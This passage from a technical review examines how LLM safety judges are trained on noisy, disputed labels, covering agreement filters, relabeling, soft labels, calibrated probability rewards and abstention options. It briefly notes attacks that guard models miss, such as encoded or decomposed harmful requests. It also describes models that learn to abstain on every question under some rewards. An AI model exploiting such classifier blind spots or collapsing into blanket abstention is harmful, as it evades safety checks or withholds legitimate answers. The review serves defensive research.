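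Agreement among the seven judges, measured by kappa, was 0.232. StrongReject and Claude Judge agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.033), while SorryBench and AILuminate reached 0.668. Agreement across all seven was lowest, at 0.095, on decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

Jeon and colleagues then kept only the responses that either no judge or at least five judges had flagged. This removed 45.4% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805.

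This kind of filter can raise kappa even when the votes are meaningless. Suppose seven judges ignore the text and each flags 30% of items at random. Their kappa is 0, but the same filter raises it to 0.62. The filter would discard 89% of the random judges' data, so the real judges clearly agree more often than they would by chance. But a high kappa after filtering is poor evidence that the remaining labels are right.

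The test results have a similar problem. On the full test set, the smaller encoder had an F1 of 0.547 and the larger one 0.449. On the items where the judges strongly agreed, the scores were about 0.8 and 0.9. Jeon and colleagues infer that label noise had limited the encoders' performance. But Claude Judge's F1 also rose on those items, from 0.319 to 0.999, without any retraining, so most of the improvement may come from removing the difficult cases. The test labels are also doubtful. The paper describes them as labels of the prompts, not the responses, but the reported precision and recall imply that only about 5% of the items are labeled harmful, which is surprisingly low for prompts from a jailbreak benchmark.

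An appendix lists two versions of each encoder, "HQ" and "NF", presumably trained with and without the filter. On the agreed items, the larger encoder has an F1 of 0.900 in its HQ version and 0.851 in its NF version. The NF version has a slightly better AUROC (0.993 against 0.984), which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, regardless of threshold. If the names do mean that, the filter mainly changed how readily the encoder flags a response.

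### Costs of dropping disputed items

Halving the training data alone does not necessarily make a judge worse. Sreedhar and colleagues found that a judge trained on 5,000 random WildGuardMix items did as well as one trained on the whole set, with an average F1 of 0.842 against 0.841. But unlike a random sample, an agreement filter changes the proportion of borderline items.

Suppose seven judges each independently call an item harmful with probability *q*, and a developer applies Jeon and colleagues' filter. The table shows how the filter affects items near the boundary.

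| *q* | Items that survive the filter | Survivors labeled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 12% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 42% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 85% | nearly 100% |

The filter removes most of the items the judges disagree on and distorts the labels of the rest. At *q* = 0.4, most votes are for "safe", but 77% of the remaining items are labeled "harmful", because a "safe" label requires a unanimous vote while a "harmful" label allows two dissenters. A judge trained on the filtered data would label almost everything "safe" at *q* = 0.2 and almost everything "harmful" at *q* = 0.5. A test set filtered in the same way would contain few items that could reveal this overconfidence.

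A symmetrical filter would remove the tilt towards "harmful", but not the overconfidence. If it kept only examples with votes of at least six to one either way, 89% of those kept at *q* = 0.6 would be labelled "harmful". Requiring unanimity would raise that to 94%.

Real judges don't vote independently, and they sometimes miss the same kinds of unsafe response. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven guard models on C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark they built from 37,660 prompts with responses. Some prompts ask for lines whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. The best model caught only 13.8% of the unsafe responses to these prompts, and the worst caught 0.7%. These figures imply that a majority vote of the seven would have missed at least three quarters of them. If a developer used such judges to label training data, an agreement filter would keep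 many of these responses with the label "safe".

C-SafeQA's own labels come from a tiered review, which makes better use of agreement. Three strong models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5) first label each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and their level of agreement determines the next step.

| Initial labels | Further model review | Share that experts inspect |
|---|---|---|
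| All three agree | none | 20% |
| Two to one | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |
| All three differ | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |

Three experts label the inspected cases without seeing one another's answers, then discuss any disagreement. Their decision overrides the models' labels. The remaining cases keep the models' unanimous label or the one from Opus.

The 20% sample matters most for catching errors the models share, because experts can find labels that are wrong even though the models agree on them. In the relabeling by Mo and colleagues described earlier, no person checked the items on which the models agreed. But the review corrects only the cases the experts read. If they overturned 2% of the unanimous labels in the sample, about 2% of the unanimous labels outside it would presumably be wrong too. The developer would then have to look for a pattern in the mistakes and relabel that kind of item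 everywhere.

The review left 465 labels as "disputed", and 365 of them come from two kinds of attack, in which either the request or the answer is encoded. Many of these disputes may be about what the text means rather than whether it is harmful. Dropping every disputed item would remove only 1.2% of C-SafeQA, but 14% of the cases in which the chatbot has to decode the request. The judge would then be trained on fewer examples of an attack it needs to recognise.

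### Relabeling from the other half of the data

Developers can try to correct disputed labels instead of dropping the examples. A judge can't easily check the labels it was trained on, because it may have memorised the wrong ones. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a method for avoiding this problem, called label distillation.

The training set has more than 1.19 million examples, some labeled by people and others by a vote of Qwen models. The team divides it into two halves, trains a teacher model on the first half and uses it to revise the labels of the second. A teacher trained on the second half then revises the first. The teacher is the larger Qwen3-32B, and the final judge trains on the revised labels with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If one refusal in twenty is mislabeled, the teacher revising it was trained on many correctly labeled refusals from the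 other half and not on the mislabeled example itself, so it will probably restore the right label.

The team tested the four-billion-parameter judge before and after this step. Qwen3Guard can also answer "controversial", so every test has a strict score, which counts that answer as unsafe, and a loose score, which counts it as safe.

| Average change in F1 | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
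| Responses | +0.50 | +0.76 |

The strict gain on prompts comes entirely from one of the seven tests, ToxicChat, where the score rose by 3.3 points. The changes on the other six cancel out. The loose gain on prompts is more even, and no test score fell. The Qwen Team attributes the improvement to the removal of noisy annotations. This is plausible, but test scores are indirect evidence. Experts could read a sample of the changed labels to estimate how many of the changes were right.

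Splitting the data does not help when both halves contain the same systematic mistake. In the earlier example, refusals of harmful requests make up a fifth of the dataset, and annotators mislabel 60% of them and 3.75% of everything else. If each teacher learned the most common label for each kind of item, it would correct nearly all the scattered errors but also change the correctly labeled refusals to "unsafe". The share of wrong labels would rise from 15% to 20%, with every refusal mislabeled. The labels would look cleaner because similar items would no longer have conflicting labels.

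Real teachers already have some knowledge before this training, so Qwen3-32B might label a polite refusal as safe regardless of what it learned from the other half. But a teacher from the same family as the models that voted on the original labels may make the same mistakes.

### Online label refinement

Yang and colleagues correct labels during reinforcement learning, using the early phase in which a model still improves on mislabeled problems. Their method, online label refinement, records the model's most common answer to each problem at every pass through the data, along with the share of rollouts that gave it. After a few passes, that answer replaces the recorded label if it meets two conditions:

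- its share of the rollouts has been rising, as measured by the slope of a straight line fitted to the shares so far;
- it is also the answer that has been the most common one on the largest number of passes.

Suppose a safety judge writes eight rollouts on the mislabeled refusal in each of five passes, and 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7 of them reach the verdict "safe". The share rises from 0.625 to 0.875, with a slope of 0.075 per pass, and "safe" is the majority verdict in every pass. If the slope exceeds the chosen threshold, the label changes from "unsafe" to "safe", and GRPO then rewards the right verdict. The label changes back if either the slope or the majority condition later fails.

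The rising share of "safe" verdicts is informative because training on the wrong label makes the judge less likely to answer "safe". The share can rise only if training on other items has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

In tests on mathematics, the method made the most difference when many labels were wrong. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on six benchmarks when the wrong labels were ones the model was unlikely to produce itself.

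| Share of labels wrong | GRPO | GRPO with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% |

With half the labels wrong, refinement restored the accuracy the model had when 10% were wrong. Over error rates from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for wrong labels of this kind and 3.9 points for the kind a safety judge would mostly face, which match the model's own mistakes.

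Yang and colleagues prove that if the right answer is already more likely than any other, the replacement label is very likely to be right, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. If a judge wrongly calls a refusal "unsafe" 60% of the time, extra rollouts make the wrong label more likely. "Unsafe" is the majority verdict in 59% of groups of eight, but in about 93% of groups of 64.

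With a biased judge, the method could then overwrite correct labels. If most of the other refusals are mislabeled, training on them makes the judge answer "unsafe" more often on a correctly labeled refusal too. That meets both conditions, so the method replaces "safe" with "unsafe", and training now rewards the mistake on an example that used to correct it. A consistent wrong majority is also more likely than in mathematics, because only one wrong verdict is possible. On contested items, a slight lean in the judge could similarly lead the method to replace an annotator's considered opinion.

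Before changing any labels, a developer could limit the damage by grouping the proposed changes by type of item and having experts read a sample from each group. If nearly all the changes to refusals went from "safe" to "unsafe", the judge's bias would be easy to see.

### Rewriting the policy

Some disagreements come from the policy, and relabeling can't resolve those until someone decides what the policy means. Zhang's grid is based on what the paper calls a constitution, a set of written policies, one for each harm topic. Each clause sets a single boundary between safe and unsafe, and a generator writes two similar prompts, one on each side. For example, the privacy policy allows a question about the address of the Norwegian parliament but not one about a named coworker's home address.

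Definitions this detailed leave annotators little to disagree about. Zhang uses no annotators, because each label is fixed before the prompt is written. This avoids careless annotation errors, but the label records what the generator was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. For example, one "unsafe" prompt asks how to get a paid song without a license, which a reader could read as a request for pirated music or as a question about when a license is necessary.

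When a clause turns out to be wrong, Zhang amends it, then judges a set of settled cases again under the new wording. One draft amendment changed the verdict on 4 of 60 settled cases, and the method rejected it for going too far. This check keeps the constitution consistent over time. But it would also reject an amendment that corrected four mistaken verdicts, so someone has to read the four cases to find out whether the earlier verdicts were right.

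A definition can settle how a contested example is labelled, but people can still dispute the label. C-SafeQA, for example, treats a chatbot that translates harmful content as having produced it, unless the response clearly places that content in a critical or otherwise safe context. In one case, a user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says that talk of its dangers only creates panic. The chatbot translates it faithfully, and the reference label is "unsafe". Yang, Huang and colleagues compare two guard models on this case, one of which labelled the translation unsafe and the other safe.

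They treat the "safe" verdict as a failure to notice what the sentence means, and under their rule it is an error. But many people would expect a translator to translate the sentence as it stands, and could understand it fully and still call the response safe. Annotators who had studied the rule would presumably almost all choose "unsafe", so nearly every pair of them would agree on such items.

A developer could measure this effect by giving the same items to two groups of annotators, one with the detailed policy and one told only to mark harmful responses. If the first group agreed more with one another and reached the second group's majority verdict, the policy would mainly have removed confusion. If the first group agreed on a verdict that most of the second group rejected, the policy would have changed what counts as harmful, and the developer would have to justify that change with reasons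 other than agreement.

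## Training on soft labels and stated probabilities

When several annotators have labeled an item, a developer can keep the split in their votes instead of choosing one label. A soft label records the share of votes for "unsafe", for example 0.6 when three of five annotators chose it. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators systematically disagree, this share is a far better estimate of the right target than any one person's vote. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO can both train on a soft label directly. GRPO can't use one unless the developer changes either the reward standardisation or what the judge has to write.

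### From votes to a soft label

A soft label estimates *q* from a small sample. If *n* annotators vote independently, the label's standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is 0.22 for five annotators and a *q* of 0.6. The table shows how five votes can split on such an item.

| Votes for "unsafe" | Chance of this result | Soft label | Soft label after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0.14 |
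| 1 | 8% | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 35% | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 8% | 1 | 0.86 |

The majority comes out as "safe" 32% of the time. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 would take 96 annotators.

The last column uses a formula from Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, a method for preference pairs. With $v_1$ votes on one side and $v_2$ on the other, the label becomes

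$$t = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c},$$

which amounts to adding *c* imaginary votes to each side. The table uses their setting of *c* = 1. At a *q* of 0.6, this roughly halves the average squared error of the label, from 0.048 to 0.025. The cost falls on clear items, because a unanimous vote of five now counts as 0.86. A developer whose items are mostly clear could choose a smaller *c*; with *c* = 0.1 the same vote gives 0.98.

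Like a single label, the share doesn't show why an annotator dissented. If annotators slip 10% of the time, a clearly unsafe item gets a soft label of 0.8 in 33% of cases. An item with a *q* of 0.8 and no slips gets the same label in 41% of cases, so the label does little to distinguish the two. Polite refusals that 60% of annotators mislabel would look just like contested items.

Developers who have only one human vote per item sometimes get soft labels from models. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists several ways: querying a judge repeatedly and averaging its answers, asking it for a number, or reading the probabilities it gives to the words for each answer. These methods all measure the model's uncertainty, which may be only weakly related to how people's votes would split.

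*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) uses three guard models to judge each item in a collection of image-and-text data. One of the models can also answer "controversial", so there are twelve possible combinations of verdicts. The researchers measured how often items with each combination were unsafe according to two existing labeled datasets, then grouped the combinations into five levels. For requests, the unsafe rates were 2.7%, 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and 96.5%. These rates are much better grounded than raw vote shares, but they describe groups of requests rather than individual ones. The middle level might consist of contested requests, or of an even mix of clearly safe and clearly unsafe requests that the three models can't tell apart.

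### A test on cyberbullying labels

The closest test on safety-type labels is in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 9,553 Instagram comments that five crowd workers had rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, leaving out any votes that a comment was not cyberbullying. All five workers agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained the same small classifier on majority labels and on soft labels, then measured how closely its predictions matched the workers' split. They used a Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual shares. A perfect match scores 0, but the best achievable score in a simulation was 0.069 because five votes are only a sample.

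They also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's output probabilities without retraining it. Their version fits 12 numbers to the annotators' splits.

| Training target | Brier score | Brier score after calibration | F1 before calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 | 0.685 |
| Majority label with uniform smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 | 0.690 |
| Soft label | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.696 |

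Soft labels clearly beat uniform smoothing before calibration, so the gain comes from knowing which comments divided people, not just from softer targets. But calibrating the majority-label model gives most of the same improvement. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores by a single number, lowered its Brier score to 0.182 without using the vote splits. The full calibration worked about as well when the researchers fitted it to one vote per comment instead of five, which helps developers with ordinary datasets. On two other datasets, about abuse and irony, temperature scaling helped again, but fitting the calibration to the vote splits added nothing.

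The models did worst on the unanimous comments, with Brier scores of 0.32 to 0.34, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on three-to-two splits. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a model trained on soft labels rarely predicts near-certainty. Chance probably explains part of the gap too. If opinion on every comment were split 60:40 between two levels, all five votes would still match on 8.8% of comments, so many of the unanimous comments may not be clear cases.

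### Soft targets for preference pairs

For a preference pair, the soft label replaces the assumption that the chosen text always wins. With a target $t_i$ for pair *i* and a margin $m_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -t_i \log\sigma(m_i) - (1-t_i)\log\sigma(-m_i),$$

which is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{t_i}{1-t_i}$. Plain DPO sets every $t_i$ to 1. Label smoothing sets every $t_i$ to $1-\varepsilon$, which gives cDPO. Cho and colleagues instead compute each target from the votes on that pair. If every pair has just one vote, their formula gives two thirds each time, and the method turns into cDPO with an assumed flip rate of one third.

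Using the raw vote share as the target gives the same average loss as recording each annotator's vote as a separate pair, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it also makes the verdicts far more lopsided than the votes. Shrinking the target for a three-to-two vote to 0.57 still moves an undecided judge to odds of about 18 to 1. That judge would end up at 60:40, matching the vote, only if the target were 0.51.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) scales down the update as the soft label approaches one half, until an evenly split pair has no effect. The cross-entropy loss above instead pulls the margin on such a pair back to zero if training on other items has moved it. This is useful for a judge that should be unsure about contested items, because ignoring the pair would leave the judge with whatever verdict it learned from the other items.

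Cho and colleagues tested their loss, VDPO, on a dataset of Reddit comments. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's responses to those of the model before preference training. These rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 2 points.

| Loss | Pythia-2.8B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA-7B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA-7B, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
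| cDPO, 10% assumed flips | 49.5% | 42.3% | 35.0% |
| cDPO, 30% assumed flips | 50.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| VDPO | 53.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

With Pythia, VDPO's lead over DPO could easily be due to chance. With LLaMA the lead is large, but strong uniform smoothing achieves about two thirds of the gain on Reddit prompts and most of it on the others. The votes also differ from annotators' choices, because Reddit users vote on each comment separately instead of comparing the two. Targets that differ between items might have a bigger advantage on a safety dataset with real votes on each pair, but none of these experiments used one.

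### Rewarding verdicts by vote share

Setting each verdict's reward to its vote share, the obvious GRPO equivalent of a soft label, does not teach the judge how divided the vote was. As shown earlier, standardisation removes the size of the gap between two rewards, so rewards of 0.6 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe" produce exactly the same advantages as 0.99 and 0.01.

The cancellation is exact only when there are two possible rewards. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) studies questions with many possible answers, and compares rewarding each answer by its frequency among the model's own votes with rewarding only the most common answer. When the most common answer is wrong, the frequency reward is closer to the true reward as long as no other wrong answer is more common than the correct one. With only two answers, the two schemes are identical after standardisation.

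If a developer omits the division by the standard deviation, the 60:40 item pushes the judge about a fifth as hard as the 99:1 item. The developer can instead keep the division and multiply each item's advantages by $|2q-1|$ afterwards, which gives a weight of 0.2 at 60:40 and 0 at an even split. If the multiplication comes before standardisation, the division cancels it. Multiplying afterwards produces the same average push as drawing a new annotator's label on every pass.

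Both changes slow the judge down on contested items, but it still moves towards certainty.

### Rewarding a stated probability

The judge can express a split if it writes a probability instead of a verdict. Let *s* be its stated probability of "unsafe", and let *y* be 1 if the annotator's label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". For one label, the Brier score is $(s-y)^2$, and its average over annotators is

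$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = q(1-q) + (s-q)^2.$$

The judge can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *s* equals *q*. At *q* = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0. A score that is best on average when *s* equals *q* is called a proper scoring rule. The logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the recorded label is another example.

Rewarding a judge by the Brier score doesn't require soft labels. One vote per item is enough if the judge is trained on many similar items, because the votes average out across them. The Brier score also makes the judge's output more informative when the labels are wrong. If annotators call 60% of polite refusals "unsafe", a judge rewarded for matching verdicts learns to flag refusals, while one rewarded by the Brier score learns to state a probability of about 0.6. A reviewer who saw many refusals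 scored near 0.6 would at least have a reason to look at them.

Standardisation causes problems here too. For example, half the rollouts on a 60:40 item might state 0.6 and the other half 0.9, with the negative Brier score against one annotator's label as the reward.

| Advantage of stating 0.9 | Label is "unsafe" (60%) | Label is "safe" (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.045 |
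| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.20 |

The overconfident rollouts lose three times as much on a "safe" label as they gain on an "unsafe" one. GRPO erases that difference when it divides by the standard deviation, so it ends up reinforcing a stated probability of 0.9 over the correct 0.6.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in training. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model to choose one of 99 probabilities. The reward was the log-probability of the recorded answer. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. The table includes expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

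| | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO drove every category to the lowest or highest probability available but hardly affected accuracy. PPO and RLOO, two other reinforcement learning algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated predictions. The figure for the gene experiments may overstate the harm somewhat, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO long after its validation reward had started to fall. They trained only with the logarithmic reward, though their analysis of the Brier score shows the same bias.

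The gene experiments are also relevant to whether single labels are enough. Each training item had one fixed result, and the model was trained on the data for up to 16 passes, but its probabilities were still well calibrated on genes that were not in the training data.

A developer with several votes per item can also avoid the bias by scoring the stated probability against the vote share. If the share is 0.6, a rollout stating 0.6 gets the best reward in its group, and dividing by the standard deviation can't change the order. Five votes will not always give a share of 0.6, but 66% of the time the share is closer to 0.6 than to 0.9, so the correct statement would score higher on average in the example above.

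### Rewarding a verdict and a confidence together

An operator who has to block or allow a response still needs a verdict. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give both an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. Applied to a judge with verdict *v* and confidence *s*, their reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[v = y] - \left(s - \mathbb{1}[v = y]\right)^2,$$

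where $\mathbb{1}[v = y]$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. If a verdict matches with probability *p*, the best confidence is *p*, and the average reward is then $p^2$. On the 60:40 item, "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36. "Safe" with 0.4 earns 0.16, and "unsafe" with complete confidence earns 0.20. The judge therefore does best by giving the majority verdict and reporting the split honestly.

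Damani and colleagues prove this for the Brier score and show that it fails for the logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a model unsure of every answer could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. A safety judge with two possible verdicts is less able to do this, because if one verdict is probably wrong, the other is probably right. To be certainly wrong, it would have to output something that is not a verdict, which a format reward can penalise.

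Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Ordinary outcome rewards gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while their reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On six other datasets, the calibration error with their reward was 0.21, which is still high but less than half the ordinary model's 0.46. In mathematics, their reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. They dropped the division by the standard deviation, so these results don't conflict with the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found.

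A second model, trained to predict when the ordinary model was right, had a calibration error of 0.07 on the trivia questions and 0.24 elsewhere. That is nearly as good, but the operator has to run two models. Reading the confidence from the probabilities of the answer's words worked badly, with an error of 0.36, because the model has usually committed to an answer by the end of its reasoning. However, those probabilities were better than the trained confidences at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so temperature scaling, which the researchers didn't test, might have corrected much of the error.

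The trivia and mathematics questions have right answers, so the model's confidence estimates the chance that its answer is correct. A judge's 0.6 is harder to interpret. It could mean that people would split 60:40 on the item, or that the item has a clear answer and the judge's label has a 60% chance of matching it. The reward does not distinguish between these two cases.

### SHALA-LLM

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, reward a model for reproducing the annotators' whole distribution. The model writes a probability for every class, and each rollout earns

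$$R = H \cdot \left(1 - D_{\text{JS}}\right),$$

where $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution and the annotators', from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. *H* is the entropy of the annotators' labels, scaled to run from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. Wu, Wang and colleagues include *H* to make contested items count for more.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was trained with groups of four rollouts. One of the datasets, ChaosNLI, has 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Another dataset, GoEmotions, contains Reddit comments labeled for emotion.

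| Reward | Distance, ChaosNLI | F1, ChaosNLI | Distance, GoEmotions | F1, GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.375 | 0.473 | 0.681 | 0.345 |
| Probability given to the majority label | 0.477 | 0.650 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Match with the annotators, without *H* | 0.192 | 0.686 | 0.449 | 0.544 |
| Match with the annotators, with *H* | 0.181 | 0.758 | 0.465 | 0.589 |

On ChaosNLI, rewarding the majority label improved F1 but left the model further from the annotators' distribution than before training. Rewarding a match with that distribution cut the distance by more than half. On a third dataset, of emotional speech, the full method reduced the distance only from 0.580 to 0.544.

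The factor *H* can't work as intended. It is the same for every rollout on an item, so standardisation cancels it, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It also can't change the balance with the drift penalty, because the researchers trained without one. In practice, *H* only removes unanimous items from training, because *H* is 0 for those items and so every reward is 0. That would be about 22% of GoEmotions, but probably very few of the ChaosNLI pairs, since 100 people rarely all agree.

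The two versions should therefore have done about equally well on ChaosNLI, but their F1 scores differ by 7 points. Each result comes from a single run, so this gap and others of its size in the table may be due to chance. The large drop in distance on ChaosNLI doesn't depend on *H* and is more convincing.

A safety developer who copied this reward would exclude every item that all the annotators found plainly safe or plainly unsafe. Leaving out *H* would keep those items and the useful part of the reward, which scores the model against the annotators' split.

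### Stated probabilities in safety judges

No published experiment appears to train a reasoning safety judge with GRPO on annotators' vote shares, but work on guard models suggests that their probabilities can be unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers it tested but give less reliable confidence estimates than its own model. Qwen3Guard also made notably more errors with a confidence above 90%.

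The choice of test labels affects such comparisons. Suppose every item in a test set has a *q* of 0.6, and a judge correctly states 0.6 for each. If the test labels are majority votes from large panels, nearly all of them are "unsafe", and the judge appears underconfident by about 40 points. If each label is instead the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, 60% are "unsafe" and the judge appears calibrated. Bisharat and colleagues cite the same objection to measuring calibration against majority labels, and compare predictions with the full split of votes instead.

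Probabilities also matter when a judge supplies the reward for training a chatbot. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained chatbots with GRPO, using a safety judge's probability as the reward. Standardisation doesn't cancel the probabilities here, because each response to a prompt gets its own. The success rate of HarmBench attacks fell to 4.0% and 15.3% for a Llama model, and to about a fifth of its starting value for a Qwen model. Rounding the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1 weakened the effect, probably because every response on the same side of the threshold then gets the same reward, so many groups of responses carry no signal. The probability reward alone also made the Llama model less helpful than before training, but adding a separate reward for helpfulness prevented this.

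## Giving contested cases their own verdict

A judge with only two verdicts has to pick a side on the drug mule's pay, even if it would put the probability of "unsafe" near one half. A developer can deal with this in three ways:

- add a contested class, so that some training items carry the label "contested" and the judge earns the reward for that verdict only on those items;
- add an option to abstain, so that every item keeps its "safe" or "unsafe" label but the judge earns a fixed, smaller reward whenever it answers "contested";
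- supply a policy with each item, so that the judge reads the operator's rules first and still answers "safe" or "unsafe".

Adding a contested class requires someone to find the contested items before training, while an option to abstain leaves that to the judge. A supplied policy is meant to settle the dispute in advance. For example, the answer about the drug mule's pay would be safe if an operator's policy allowed any figure that newspapers print, but unsafe if another operator's policy forbade all information about earnings from crime.

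### When abstaining pays

Suppose a verdict that matches the label earns 1, a mismatch earns 0, and "contested" earns *r*. If a share *q* of annotators call an item unsafe, the verdict "unsafe" earns *q* on average and "safe" earns $1-q$. Abstaining therefore pays best when *r* is larger than both, which means

$$1-r < q < r.$$

With *r* = 0.7, the judge earns the most by answering "contested" when *q* is between 0.3 and 0.7. On an evenly split item, it earns 0.7 for "contested" and 0.5 for either verdict, but at *q* = 0.9 it earns more by answering "unsafe". In pattern recognition, this is known as Chow's reject rule.

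The reward for answering "contested" has to be above 0.5, because the better of the other two verdicts earns at least that much on average. It also has to stay well below 1, because labels contain mistakes. If annotators mislabel 10% of clear items at random, the right verdict on a clear item earns only 0.9 on average. A reward of 0.95 for "contested" would then make it the best answer to every item in the dataset.

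Even a reward of 0.7 for abstaining can be too high early in training. A judge that is right 65% of the time at first earns an average of 0.65 from its verdicts, so it would score higher by abstaining on everything before it has learned to tell the clear items apart.

GRPO's standardisation also interferes with the rule. Suppose that some rollouts on an item say "unsafe" and the rest say "contested". If the label is "unsafe", the rewards are 1 and 0.7, and "unsafe" wins by 0.3. If the label is "safe", the rewards are 0 and 0.7, and "contested" wins by 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two gaps count equally. If training uses a new annotator's label on each pass, the average push towards "unsafe" is proportional to

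$$q - r \;\text{ without the division, and }\; 2q-1 \;\text{ with it.}$$

At *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, the judge moves towards "contested" without the division and towards "unsafe" with it, because the division cancels out the size of the abstention reward.

It still matters in groups that contain all three verdicts. If three rollouts say "unsafe", three say "safe" and two say "contested", each "contested" rollout gets an advantage of +0.34, whether the label is "safe" or "unsafe". The judge may therefore answer "contested" more often at first. But once "safe" verdicts become rare, standardisation pushes the judge towards "unsafe". A developer who wants a reward of 0.7 to produce a cut-off of 0.7 should leave out the division by the standard deviation.

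### Three-valued rewards on factual questions

The main experiments with this kind of reward concern factual questions, where a model can answer or say that it doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used standard GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B on questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents provided. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. When wrong answers and abstentions instead earned the same reward, the model almost never abstained and got 39.5% of the questions wrong. The three-valued reward reduced that to 19.4%, while right answers fell from 60.3% to 56.6%.

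They also tried other rewards for abstaining. The second column of the table shows these rewards converted to the scale used above, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| Abstention reward | On a scale from 0 to 1 | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

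Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, and 6.1 of those points (63%) replaced right answers. This fits the rule, under which the extra abstentions should fall on questions that the model has a 50% to 75% chance of getting right.

A safety developer shouldn't copy the neutral reward of 0. It corresponds to *r* = 0.5, so abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. That often happens with factual questions, which have many possible wrong answers, but it can't happen when there are only two verdicts.

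In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with different abstention rewards, but the share of questions it answered barely changed. They therefore found less control over abstention than Wei and colleagues did. One reason may be that rewards are standardised within each group, which cancels out the size of the abstention reward when a group has only two kinds of outcome.

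*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure, the "abstention trap". Models trained with TruthRL's rewards quickly abstained more and often ended up abstaining on every question. All the rollouts then earn the same reward, so learning stops. The paper traces the collapse to groups of rollouts that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in these groups, and early in training they were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining 83.0% of the time and answering 11.9% correctly, compared with 23.0% before training.

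A safety judge should produce fewer such groups, because even a guess matches the label half the time. But the trap can still occur if *r* is higher than the judge's early accuracy.

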